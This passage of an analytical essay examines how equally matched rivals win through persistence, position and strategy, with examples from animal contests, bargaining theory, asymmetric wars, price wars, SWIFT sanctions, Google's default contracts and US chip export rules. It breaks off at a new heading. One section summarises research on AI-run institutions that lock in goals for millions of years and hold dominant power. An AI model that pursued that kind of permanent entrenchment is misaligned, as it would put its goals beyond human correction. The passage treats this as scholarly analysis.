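With a $10 prize and a cost of $1 a minute, the average player is prepared to stay ten minutes, and one in twenty is prepared to stay more than half an hour. The average contest lasts only five minutes, because it ends when the less persistent player leaves. Each player therefore pays $5 on average and wins $10 half the time, so the expected gain is zero. Animals don't starve from this, because the prize, v, is only the advantage of winning over losing. For a bird that loses a territory, v is the difference in value between that territory and the next best one.

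The model also implies that a contestant should not reveal how long it intends to stay, because an opponent that knew the contestant would leave soon would wait. In the study Maynard Smith considered most relevant, on Siamese fighting fish, contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual loser behaved much like the winner until near the end. The distribution itself is harder to test because, as Parker and Thompson (1980) point out in *Dung Fly Struggles*, nobody can observe how long the winner would have stayed. They therefore had to work out what the model implies for the length of whole struggles.

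Between truly equal animals, then, the more persistent one wins, but chance determines which one that is. Both would do better by tossing a coin. Maynard Smith found that any visible difference between them can replace the coin toss, even one that would not help in a fight. Suppose the animal that arrived first is always prepared to stay longer than the prize is worth, and the later arrival always leaves at once. Neither animal benefits from breaking this rule, and each now gets $5 on average instead of nothing.

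Hamadryas baboons seem to do something similar. In an experiment by Hans Kummer, a male spent 15 minutes with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. The second male avoided a conflict when Kummer let him in. Later Kummer swapped the males' roles with a different female, and again the male that had arrived first kept her.

### Caring more or paying less

Now suppose A values the prize at $20 and B values it at $10. Only the ratio of value to cost matters, so A would have the same advantage if both valued the prize at $10 but A paid 50 cents a minute.

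Oddly, if both sides still wait at random, A is more likely to lose, even though it values the prize twice as much as B does. Each side has to leave at a rate that makes its opponent indifferent between staying and going. B must leave at a rate of 5% a minute, because a 5% chance of winning $20 is worth the $1 a minute that waiting costs A. A must leave at 10% a minute, because the prize is worth only $10 to B. A's rate is twice B's, so A leaves first two times out of three.

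This equilibrium is fragile, and there is another in which A never leaves and B leaves at once. In 1982 the biologists Peter Hammerstein and Geoffrey Parker showed that if animals occasionally mistake their role, the stable outcome is that the winner is the side for which the prize is worth more relative to what it loses by continuing.

The more intuitive result also appears if each side knows only its own valuation. Suppose all valuations between $0 and $10 are equally likely and waiting costs $1 a minute. In the symmetric equilibrium, a player who values the prize at v is prepared to pay up to

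−v − 10 ln(1 − v/10)

That is $1.93 for someone who values the prize at $5, and $14.03 for someone who values it at $9. Paying more than the prize is worth can be rational, because money already spent is gone and the player is only deciding whether to pay for another minute. In this equilibrium the player who values the prize more always wins, however small the difference, which corresponds to an infinite r in Tullock's formula. But Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that the game has many other equilibria, in which otherwise equal players behave very differently because of a visible difference that doesn't affect their payoffs. For example, redheads may win if everyone expects them to hold out.

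### Patience at the bargaining table

Persistence also matters when the two sides can divide the prize. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two people who take turns proposing how to share something. If one refuses an offer, they make the next proposal a round later, when the prize is worth less. A player whose patience d is 0.9 values £1 in the next round at 90p now.

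When A proposes, it has to leave B just as much as B would get by refusing and proposing next. If x is A's share when A proposes and y is B's share when B proposes, then

1 − x = d_B y

1 − y = d_A x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the proposer's share:

x = (1 − d_B) / (1 − d_A d_B)

If both players have a patience of 0.9, A gets 0.1/0.19, or 53%. If A's patience rises to 0.95, it gets 0.1/0.145, or 69%. A would still get 66% if B made the first proposal, so A's extra patience matters far more than moving first. When rounds are very short, the first proposer's advantage disappears, but a player who loses value half as fast as the other gets two-thirds.

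Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed amount for each round. The player with the lower cost then gets all or almost all of the prize. If the prize is £100 and a round costs A £1 and B £2, A takes the whole £100 when it proposes first. When B proposes first, B keeps only £1. The result would be nearly the same if their costs differed by only a penny.

Nobody in these models waits, because both sides can work out the result, so the first proposal is accepted. Real opponents often fail to settle, for reasons discussed later, and they also depart from the formula. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal patience and found that the outcomes depended on learning and fairness as well as rational calculation. Players tended to refuse very unequal offers, which limits what a patient opponent can get.

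### Big nations and small wars

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) gives the best-known military version of the argument. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with about 15,000 locally based troops, yet lost it in 1954 with nearly 200,000 there. The decisive battle, Dien Bien Phu, involved only 3% of them, so France could have sent more, but its government no longer had the political support.

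Mack traces this to unequal stakes. Rebels in a colony could not invade France or the United States, so the larger country's survival was never in question. The rebels were fighting a total war, while the larger country had to weigh the war against schools, taxes and elections. Spreading its troops out to hold territory also left them open to attack, and concentrating them left other places unguarded. Sending enough troops to do both increased the burden at home. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's summary that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose."

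In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) objects that a country's power is a poor guide to how much it cares about winning. Britain fought two small Boer republics in 1899 partly because it thought the route to India, and so its empire, depended on southern Africa. He adds that unequal stakes don't explain why some lopsided wars end quickly while others drag on, or why weaker sides have won more often over time.

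Arreguín-Toft's explanation is a mismatch of strategies. A direct approach means attacking or resisting the opponent's armed forces, while an indirect approach means targeting the opponent's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare or, on the stronger side, systematic violence against civilians. If both sides choose the same approach, the stronger side keeps its advantage. If they choose opposite approaches, the war drags on and the stronger country runs out of public support for it. The table shows the results for lopsided wars between 1800 and 1998. The number of wars is calculated from the percentages Arreguín-Toft gives for each half-century.

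| Approaches | Wars | Stronger side won | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | about 148 | 76% | 2.7 years |
| Opposite | about 22 | 37% | 4.9 years |

The pattern fits the theory, but it explains only a minority of the upsets. The stronger side failed to win roughly 49 of these wars, and in about 35 of them both sides used the same approach. Some of the upsets were stalemates or unfinished wars, which Arreguín-Toft counts as losses for the stronger side.

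The gaps are also smaller than they sound. Arreguín-Toft multiplies each country's population by the size of its armed forces, halves the stronger side's total, and includes wars where that halved total is at least five times the weaker side's. A war therefore qualifies if one side has 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as the other.

Choosing a strategy is part of capability, so two equally capable sides would be equally good at it. They might still have different strategies available. A guerrilla army needs somewhere to hide and a population that will feed it, and an army in a foreign country may have neither.

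The aim of a war affects how much persistence matters. An army can seize an airfield without the enemy's cooperation, but to get a treaty signed it has to make the enemy give up. Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* summarizes Sullivan's 2008 study of military interventions by major powers. Interventions with aims that force alone could achieve lasted 15 months on average, and 75% succeeded. Interventions that depended on the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average and succeeded less than half the time.

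### Inferring resolve from the result

Mack's argument can easily become circular. If we judge whether the weaker country cared more by whether it won, no result could count against the theory.

In *Resolve in international politics*, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer (2019) tried to avoid this by measuring resolve, the willingness to stand firm, separately from who won. He ran experiments on Americans' support for military interventions and analyzed interventions by great powers between 1946 and 2003. In both, resolve came from a combination of the situation and lasting traits, of the same kind that psychologists use to explain willpower. Resolve still helped explain outcomes when measured this way, which answers the charge that it is only a label for winning but doesn't show that it outweighs resources.

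Some of the evidence in Mack's article doesn't depend on hindsight. Mack finished it before Portugal's coup of April 1974, and it described the country's rulers as divided over the cost of their wars in Africa. The new government gave up the colonies within two years.

### Vietnam

In 1965 the United States had about ten times as many people and soldiers as North Vietnam. American strategists assumed that the Communists would give up once they had suffered enough. The Communists kept fighting even though their losses relative to population were almost without precedent in modern history, as Mueller found in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*.

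The National Archives' *Vietnam War U.S. Military Fatal Casualty Statistics* lists 58,220 American deaths, about one for every 3,300 Americans. WorldAtlas' *How Many Americans Were Killed In The Vietnam War?* reports Vietnam's official 1995 estimate that 1.1 million Communist fighters were killed. That is one in 32 of the roughly 35 million people in North and South Vietnam, or about a hundred times the American rate. The comparison is rough because most statistics on the war other than those for American forces are unreliable, according to *The War in Numbers* (2025). But even if only half as many Communist fighters died, the rate would still be about fifty times the American one.

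Evidence from before the result is a better guide to how much each side valued victory than the result itself, which doesn't establish that the Communists valued it a hundred times as highly. The United States never had more than a quarter of 1% of its population in Vietnam, and it limited the war partly for fear of fighting China. North Vietnam greatly widened its draft in 1967, to ages estimated at 16 to 45, according to DocsTeach's *Graph of Comparative Actual Casualties*.

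The Tet offensive of 1968 shows how a side can lose on the battlefield and still weaken its opponent's will to fight. American forces defeated the attackers and killed a great many of them, but the scale of the attack shocked the American public. President Johnson decided not to stand again, and for the first time the government refused the army's request for more men, in this case about 200,000. On Arreguín-Toft's account, the North had lost militarily by 1969. It withdrew some of its troops, reduced the fighting and waited for public opinion to force an American withdrawal, which came in 1973.

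Mack's version fits less well in other ways. Mueller notes that taking the South was far from essential to the survival of the North Vietnamese state. Arreguín-Toft attributes the North's resolve to nationalism and anger at American bombing instead. South Vietnam's government had its survival most obviously at stake, yet it fell in 1975 to a conventional invasion with tanks and artillery. The North outlasted its strongest opponent, the United States, and then won the rest of the war with a regular army.

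There may also have been a breaking point that the United States chose not to reach. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, concluded in 1967 that reaching it would have meant something close to genocide. SMA's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk by Kertzer, makes the more general point that nobody can observe resolve directly or easily find an opponent's breaking point. A government that plans to outlast its opponent therefore has to guess how much resolve the opponent has.

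### Price wars and shrinking industries

Economists have applied Maynard Smith's model to price wars, as *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (1988) notes. In the older explanation for who wins them, known as the deep pocket or long purse, a firm with large reserves cuts its price below cost, and both firms make losses until the poorer one runs out of money. The economist Lester Telser analysed this explanation in 1966.

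A price war is expensive for a big firm. Suppose firm A sells 300 units a week, firm B sells 100, and each loses £1 a unit. B can survive for 50 weeks on £5,000, but A needs more than £15,000 to outlast it. Telser pointed out that if both firms know how the price war would end, they have good reason to avoid it. For instance, A could buy B at a price that reflects A's threat.

The theory also has to explain why nobody lends B the money. If B is as efficient as A, a bank that kept it alive could share its later profits, and A would have no reason to start a price war. Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein argued in 1990 that B can still lose because lenders cannot easily tell whether a firm's profits are really low or its managers are hiding money. Lenders protect themselves by threatening to cut off funding after a bad year, but this gives A a reason to cause one. They could discourage A by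 promising to keep funding B regardless, but B's managers would then have less reason to repay.

A larger firm may even be the first to leave. In 1985 Pankaj Ghemawat and Barry Nalebuff studied an industry where demand is shrinking and each firm must run at full capacity or close. Suppose firm A can make 30 units a year and firm B can make 10, both at a cost of £10 a unit. The price starts at £55 minus £1 for every unit on sale, and falls by a further £1 each year. If both firms stay, they can break even until year 5. Alone in the market, A could break even until year 15 and B until year 35, because B's smaller output lowers the price less.

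By year 15 A has to leave even if B has already gone. B therefore knows that if it waits until then, it will have 20 profitable years alone, worth about £2,000. Waiting from year 5 would cost it at most about £500. A can work out that B will not leave, so A closes in year 5, as soon as the two of them start losing money.

The result depends on A being unable to shrink. In a later model by Ghemawat and Nalebuff, where firms could reduce capacity gradually, the larger firm cut back first until the two were the same size, and then they shrank together. The order of exit can also reverse if operating at a large scale makes costs much lower.

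### When persistence is just resources

A contestant stays until it either runs out of resources or decides that the prize is no longer worth the fight. Persistence amounts to having more resources only in the first case. One test is whether more money would have kept the loser in the contest. It would have kept Telser's poorer firm in the price war. The United States still had plenty of money and soldiers in 1973, so more of either would probably not have kept it in Vietnam.

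Patience in Rubinstein's model is harder to classify. A worker with a year's savings can turn down a poor wage offer more easily than one whose rent is due on Friday, so wealth often produces patience. But two equally rich people can differ in how much they mind waiting.

Ghemawat and Nalebuff's example separates the two most clearly. Even when the firms have equal reserves and equal unit costs, the smaller one lasts longer because its smaller output stays profitable in a smaller market. A researcher who compared their factories or sales would wrongly expect the larger firm to win.

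### AI systems that do not tire or change their goals

An AI system doesn't get bored or homesick, which makes a long contest easier to sustain. But it still needs electricity and computing power that its owner could use for something else, and the owner can switch it off. Its tirelessness doesn't help much if voters or shareholders tire of the contest. If both sides have equally tireless systems, neither gains an advantage from them.

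Stable goals could matter more, because they make a commitment believable. If B could verify that A's system will never give up, B should leave at once. Announcing this isn't enough, because anyone can say it. If both sides build systems that cannot give up, neither benefits, and the contest continues until one runs out of resources.

The most detailed work on stable goals is the 2022 report *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It examines how long an institution run by AI systems at least as capable as people could pursue the same goals. The goals of human institutions drift because members die and their successors interpret the founders' wishes differently. Digital systems could store a detailed record of those wishes in many places and compare the copies to correct errors. The institution could also restart a system from an earlier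 version if its goals began to change, or consult a preserved version when a rule was unclear.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could keep its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, without outside intervention. (A patient institution might also save more for the long run, which could make it harder for rivals to match.) Their argument requires AI systems that faithfully pursue the goals they are given, which they consider achievable with enough investment. They mainly argue that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. Their scenario for worldwide lock-in starts with most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution and giving it the means to defend itself. It therefore explains how a dominant institution could keep its power, but not how one of several equals would become dominant.

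## The view that access and position decide

An agent can also beat an equal by controlling a route the equal has to use, or something it needs and can't get elsewhere. The owner of the only ferry across a river can charge a high fare without being cleverer, richer or more patient than the passengers. This is hard to test on historical cases, because good positions tend to go to agents that were already strong. An army that holds a castle may win because of the walls, or because it was already strong enough to take the castle. Sociologists separated the effects of position and strength in the laboratory by assigning positions at random.

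### Splitting points with neighbours

Karen Cook and Richard Emerson began these experiments in the 1970s. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) describes the design that became standard. The experimenter randomly assigns each person a place in a network, which they keep throughout. Linked players bargain over how to split a fixed pool of points, often 24, and get nothing if they don't agree before time runs out. Because the assignment is random, good and bad bargainers are equally likely to get any given place.

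Suppose three players form a line, A–B–C, and each can make only one deal per round, splitting 24 points with a neighbor. A and C can deal only with B, so one of them gets nothing each round. If A and B split the first 24 points evenly, C does better next round by offering B 13 and keeping 11. That leaves A with nothing, so A offers 14. The offers can keep rising until A and C would each keep only one point. *Predicting Patterns of Exchange in Economic Exchange Networks*, by Borch and Girard, reports that B ended up with about 23 of the 24 points in experiments by David Willer and others.

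B doesn't have to bargain hard for this. In *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks*, Thye, Lovaglia and Markovsky found that players lowered their demands more after missing out on a deal than they raised them after making one. Most of the change therefore happens because the players at the ends of the line concede.

Emanuelson (2013), in *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure*, explains a formula that predicts where the offers stop. A player's resistance to a deal worth P points is

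(P_max − P) / (P − P_con)

P_max is the most a player could hope for, and P_con is what the player gets if the talks fail. Two players agree at the point where their resistances are equal. With no alternatives, that is 12 points each. If B already has an offer of 12 from A, B's P_con rises from 0 to 12, and B and C agree on 15.9 for B. Taking that offer back to A gets B 17.8, and the next round gets B 18.9. B's share keeps rising toward 23, by a smaller amount each round.

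Standard game theory gives nearly the same answer. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe one seller facing two buyers. In any stable outcome, the seller gets the whole gain from the trade, because if the buyer who made the deal kept any of it, the other buyer could offer the seller more.

B is strong because it can always find a partner, not because it is in the middle. In a five-person line, A–B–C–D–E, C is the most central and has as many neighbours as B or D, but it is left without a partner if A deals with B and D deals with E. This makes C excludable. B and D are not excludable, because A and E have nobody else to turn to. In Borch and Girard's own experiment, B and D averaged 17.5 points in the first deal of a round, which left 6.5 for whichever neighbour they dealt with.

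A strong position can also disappear during a round. When C dealt with D first, A and B had only each other, and B's average fell to 13.9. When D and E dealt first, A, B and C became a three-person line, and B averaged 18.8, well below the usual 23, perhaps because B held the stronger position too briefly for the offers to climb. Borch and Girard's samples were small, but both changes were in the direction the theory implies.

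The outcome also depends on how many deals the central player needs. Emanuelson gives the example of a film director negotiating with three actors. If the director can hire only one, the actors compete and the director gets nearly everything. If the film needs all three, the director is in the weaker position, especially in the last negotiation, when a refusal would waste the first two contracts. If the director can use any number of them, neither side has an advantage.

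Players in weak positions can sometimes overcome their disadvantage by acting together. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which Cook and Mary Gillmore let the two weaker players in a three-person network form a coalition. The weaker players did this more often when their disadvantage was greater, and they then split the profits almost equally with the strong player.

Extreme advantages may also be less common than the experiments suggest. In *Exchange Networks*, van Assen (2003) classified all 142,660 possible networks of up to nine players and found that only 4% gave anyone a strong advantage of the kind B has, compared with 43% of the 51 networks researchers had studied. But real networks aren't a random sample of the possible ones, and somebody who would gain from a strong position will try to create it.

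### Possession and high ground

Maynard Smith's waiting animals could save time by letting the first to arrive win. The same rule helps when fights cause injuries, as in the hawk–dove game. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a dove displays and retreats if its opponent attacks. An animal using a third strategy, which Maynard Smith called bourgeois, plays hawk when it owns the territory and dove when it is the intruder. The table shows average payoffs if the prize is worth 10, an injury subtracts 20, and each animal is the owner half the time.

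| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Bourgeois | −2.5 | 7.5 | 5 |

Once everyone plays bourgeois, no other strategy does better against it, so respect for ownership lasts as long as the harm from an injury is greater than the value of the prize. If that harm were only 6, a hawk among bourgeois animals would average 6, more than the others, and respect for ownership would collapse.

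The arithmetic works equally well for the opposite rule, under which the intruder always wins. J. Wesley Burgess reported in 1976 that a Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*, follows this rule. A spider that loses its hiding place runs into a neighbour's, and the neighbour leaves to look for another. But this is rare, and in most species that biologists have studied, residents win most contests.

The best-known evidence comes from speckled wood butterflies, whose males compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In 1978 the biologist Nick Davies reported that the owner of a patch always drove off an intruder after a brief spiral flight. Davies then captured owners, let other males settle in their patches, and released the original owners, who lost to the new ones. When two males both behaved as owners of the same patch, their flights lasted about ten times as long.

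The same butterfly won as an owner and lost as an intruder, which suggests that possession alone decided the contest, but later work made this less certain. In 2004 Darrell Kemp and Christer Wiklund argued that residents of this species win mainly because the more aggressive males end up with the patches. If so, many of these contests were between unequal rivals. Residents may also persist longer because they have more to lose. In John Krebs's experiments on great tits, a replacement bird was more likely to keep a territory the longer it had been there before the original owner returned, perhaps because a bird that knows the food and the neighbours values the territory more.

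Terrain can also help one side learn more about its rivals. Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues followed two neighbouring chimpanzee groups in Côte d'Ivoire for three years (*Chimpanzees make tactical use of high elevation in territorial contexts*, 2023). Chimpanzees that climbed a hill near the border stopped there 58% of the time when heading towards the border, but only 25% when heading back. They mostly rested quietly on these hills, where it is easier to hear distant rivals calling or drumming on tree roots.

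The chimpanzees' next moves fit that explanation. After a stop on a high hill, the estimated chance that they would advance was 40% if the rivals were 500 metres away and 60% if they were 3 kilometres away. After a stop on low ground, it was about 40% at any distance. This difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Lemoine and colleagues didn't test whether groups that used hills won more fights. Hills seem to help chimpanzees avoid bad encounters, more by giving them information than by making them stronger.

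In human warfare, good ground helps the defender in the fighting itself. By a common rule of thumb, an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender in a prepared position. In Tullock's formula with r = 1, a defender whose effort counts triple has a 75% chance of beating an equal force. Attackers have often won with much less than a three-to-one advantage, but they can usually choose where to attack and avoid the strongest positions, so their record understates the value of good ground.

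### Chokepoints between states

States can hold positions like B's. In "Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article in *International Security*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks have concentrated power, although many people expected them to spread it. Newcomers to a network connect to whatever most others already use, so traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic to learn what its rivals are doing, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut a rival off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect.

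Their main example of both is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records by subpoena to trace terrorist funding. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, although a European oil embargo and American threats against other buyers also contributed.

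Iran was so much weaker than its opponents that it would probably have suffered anyway. A dispute between the United States and the European Union is a better test, because in 2018 the two had economies of similar size. When President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran that year and restored sanctions, European governments wanted their companies to keep trading with Iran. The EU prohibited European companies from obeying the American sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to handle payments without dollars. Total, Maersk and other large firms still left Iran, because they needed American banks and customers and risked losing access to both if they stayed. INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023.

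In this dispute, position mattered more than total resources. The dollar became central because the American economy was then far larger than any other. A position can therefore preserve an advantage after the gap in resources that created it has shrunk.

The usual reply is that using a chokepoint encourages other countries to build around it, a risk Farrell and Newman also discuss. Suppose losing access to a network would cost a country $100 billion, and building its own would cost $30 billion. Building pays if the country thinks its chance of losing access is above 30%. One well-publicized cut-off can raise many countries' estimates above that level, including some that were never targets. Russia began building its own bank messaging system in 2014, after Western politicians talked of disconnecting it from SWIFT, and China opened a cross-border payment system the following year.

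How much protection this gives depends on what has to be replaced. Mines and factories are expensive but possible to build. After China held back shipments of rare earths to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and reduced China's share of its supply from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. A payment network is harder to replace because its value comes from everyone else using it, which is partly why INSTEX failed.

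Two sides can also each control a chokepoint the other depends on. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets, while the United States restricted exports of chips and other technology to China. Neither could quickly replace what the other controlled. That autumn the two governments suspended their newest restrictions for a year.

### Paying to be the default

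A company can buy a position. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, so searches typed into Safari on a new iPhone go to Google unless the user changes a setting. In 2021 Google paid $26.3 billion for such defaults to Apple, other phone makers, browser companies and mobile networks. About half of all American searches went through the defaults these contracts covered, and Google handled about 90% of American searches overall. In August 2024 the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through such contracts.

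The court treated Microsoft's Edge browser as evidence that defaults matter. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, is the default in Edge and had about 80% of searches there, compared with roughly 6% nationwide. The comparison exaggerates the effect, since people who prefer Google often replace Edge with Chrome.

A field experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), gives a more careful estimate. Requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. A third of the users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it. So most people choose Google when asked, but some of that preference comes from never having tried Bing.

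Mehta accepted that Google had a better search engine than Bing, but the contracts helped keep it better. A search engine improves by recording what people search for and click on, and Google's rivals had far fewer searches to learn from. Google's position therefore added to its capability, so anyone who compared the two products afterwards would have underestimated how much position had contributed.

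An equally good rival would also have had trouble buying the position. Google paid Apple 36% of its revenue from searches in Safari. To match that payment, a rival that earned half as much per search, because it had fewer advertisers, would have to pay 72% of its revenue from those searches, and one that earned a third as much would have to pay 108%.

In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also let it keep paying for default settings, partly because browser makers such as Mozilla depend on the money. But he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search index and data about users' behaviour with qualified competitors. A later order limited default contracts to one year. Rivals can therefore bid for the position every year, but Google can still outbid them. Sharing data may help rivals more in the long run,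 because it reduces the quality advantage that Google gained from being the default. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

Mehta showed restraint partly because AI companies had become serious competitors since the case began. Someone who asks a chatbot a question doesn't use the search box that Google paid for, so these companies had started to bypass the chokepoint before any court removed it.

### What an AI agent can reach

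AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps on a user's behalf, depend on access in several ways. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, divide the advantages they can give into three dimensions:

- Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. The law, the local infrastructure, the price or the language can each prevent it.
- Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability and disposition (an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service). It also includes how well the agent can use outside tools such as databases and payment systems.
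- Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once.

In this report's terms, availability is a form of access and quantity is the number of copies. Quality combines capability and speed with another form of access, since even a highly capable agent can't book a flight if the airline's website blocks it. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, and point out that the two can change separately. For example, falling prices may give nearly everyone an intelligent agent while a few companies still decide which agents can use their systems.

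Disputes over access have already started. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts and bought things for them. Amazon sells its own shopping assistant. If shops can choose which agents to admit, an admitted agent can beat an excluded one that is equally good at finding bargains.

Open-weight models free users from depending on one provider, but running them well still takes hardware and engineers, which richer users have more of. Renting a model over the internet avoids that expense, but lets the provider change the terms or withdraw the service.

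Sharp and colleagues think these advantages matter more with agents than with earlier technology because agents will negotiate and bid against each other directly. Two people with different spreadsheets still haggle over a house themselves, but if their agents haggle for them, a gap between the agents may directly affect the price. They also expect that cheap, widely available agents could narrow existing gaps, for instance by filling in forms that now require a lawyer. Their framework classifies the possible advantages but doesn't measure which has the largest effect.

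### Renting chips abroad

The supply of advanced chips is the chokepoint that matters most to the companies building these models. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years it was less clear whether Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes this gap in the government's legal powers. Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, was reportedly still looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe in November 2026 (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

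That month the US government moved to close the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the purpose is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with parent companies there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 330 of its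 newer B200s, whereas developers train leading models on tens of thousands. Data centres linked to work as one count together, so an operator can't stay below the limit just by spreading the chips over several buildings.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

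Moonshot reacted within days. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot had abandoned a contract to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The company was willing to spend the $150 million, so more money would not have solved its problem. As with Russia's army in 1904, resources count only if a side can bring them to the contest.

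The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Going from six months to 12 would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six. The slower schedule alone would therefore put Moonshot about three months further behind on average, and having fewer chips could also make each model weaker.

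Rules like this are hard to enforce, so they may not cut off access completely. In July 2026 a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model (Stan, 2026, *White House*), though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official was right, the earlier restrictions made access harder but did not prevent it.

The other way round the restrictions is to use Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. Running a finished model on them has been easier than training a new one. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek, another leading Chinese laboratory, had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for training while still using Huawei's to run the model. By January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu had released an image generator, GLM-Image, that it said it had trained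 entirely on Huawei hardware. An image generator is a much smaller job than a leading language model, and Huawei also has to make enough chips, which limits how quickly Chinese laboratories can switch. (The measured gaps in models and computing capacity come up with the question of whether early leads last.)

The switch is due partly to American restrictions and partly to Chinese policy. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the weaker Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed, which gave Huawei more customers. Developers stay with Nvidia largely because of CUDA, the software they use to program its chips, and moving to Huawei's Ascend chips means rewriting and testing a great deal of code. A laboratory that has already done that work has less reason to go back to Nvidia, even if the United States later lifts the restrictions.

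## Whether rivals can copy a winning strategy

Moonshot's managers knew what their American rivals were doing with Nvidia's best chips, but they couldn't get enough of the chips to do the same. If each side in a contest could do whatever the other does, a side with half the resources could expect half of the outcome, and a side with a tenth could expect a tenth. Speed, persistence and position would matter only as things that resources can buy.

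The term "strategy-stealing" comes from an older argument about board games. Suppose the second player in Hex had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy as if playing second, since an extra piece never hurts in Hex. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The argument shows only that any strategy open to one side would have been open to the other, and it doesn't involve watching an opponent and imitating the moves.

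### What a majority can guarantee

In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor extends this kind of reasoning to many players. Each player chooses an action, and the rules then divide a total of 1 among them. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares.

Suppose 99 of 100 players form an alliance against the last one. Each of the 99 can follow the same policy as the lone player. If the policy involves chance, such as "dig for gold on a randomly chosen hill", each makes its own random choice. By symmetry, all 100 players then expect the same share, 1%, so the alliance expects 99%. If the rival is a group, the alliance divides into groups of the same size.

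More generally, for any whole number k above 1, a side with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total. The side needs to know its rival's policy, but not which hill the rival will pick or where the gold is.

| Share of the players | Share of the total it can be sure to expect |
|---|---|
| 49% | almost nothing |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% |
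| 99% | 99% |

A 60% side can guarantee itself only 50% because it can form just one group as large as its rival, and its leftover members may lose. Suppose five people each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays £1, which the smaller group shares. Two allies choose different colours. If the other three split two to one, three people lose £1 each and two gain £1.50 each, so the allies gain 50p overall. If the other three all choose the same colour, the allies gain £3. After rescaling so that the shares add up to 1, the three can get at most half.

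A side with 49% of the players isn't guaranteed a useful share of the winnings. In a game that Taylor describes, everyone picks a number, say from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the majority's number share the whole prize. A 51% alliance can secretly agree on a random number, which each outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing, so the outsiders together can expect at most 0.1% of the prize.

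The result is therefore much more informative about lopsided contests than about close ones. Two exactly equal sides can each secure half if each knows the other's policy. But a side with 51% might get anything from half to nearly everything, depending on the game.

### From a game to the world

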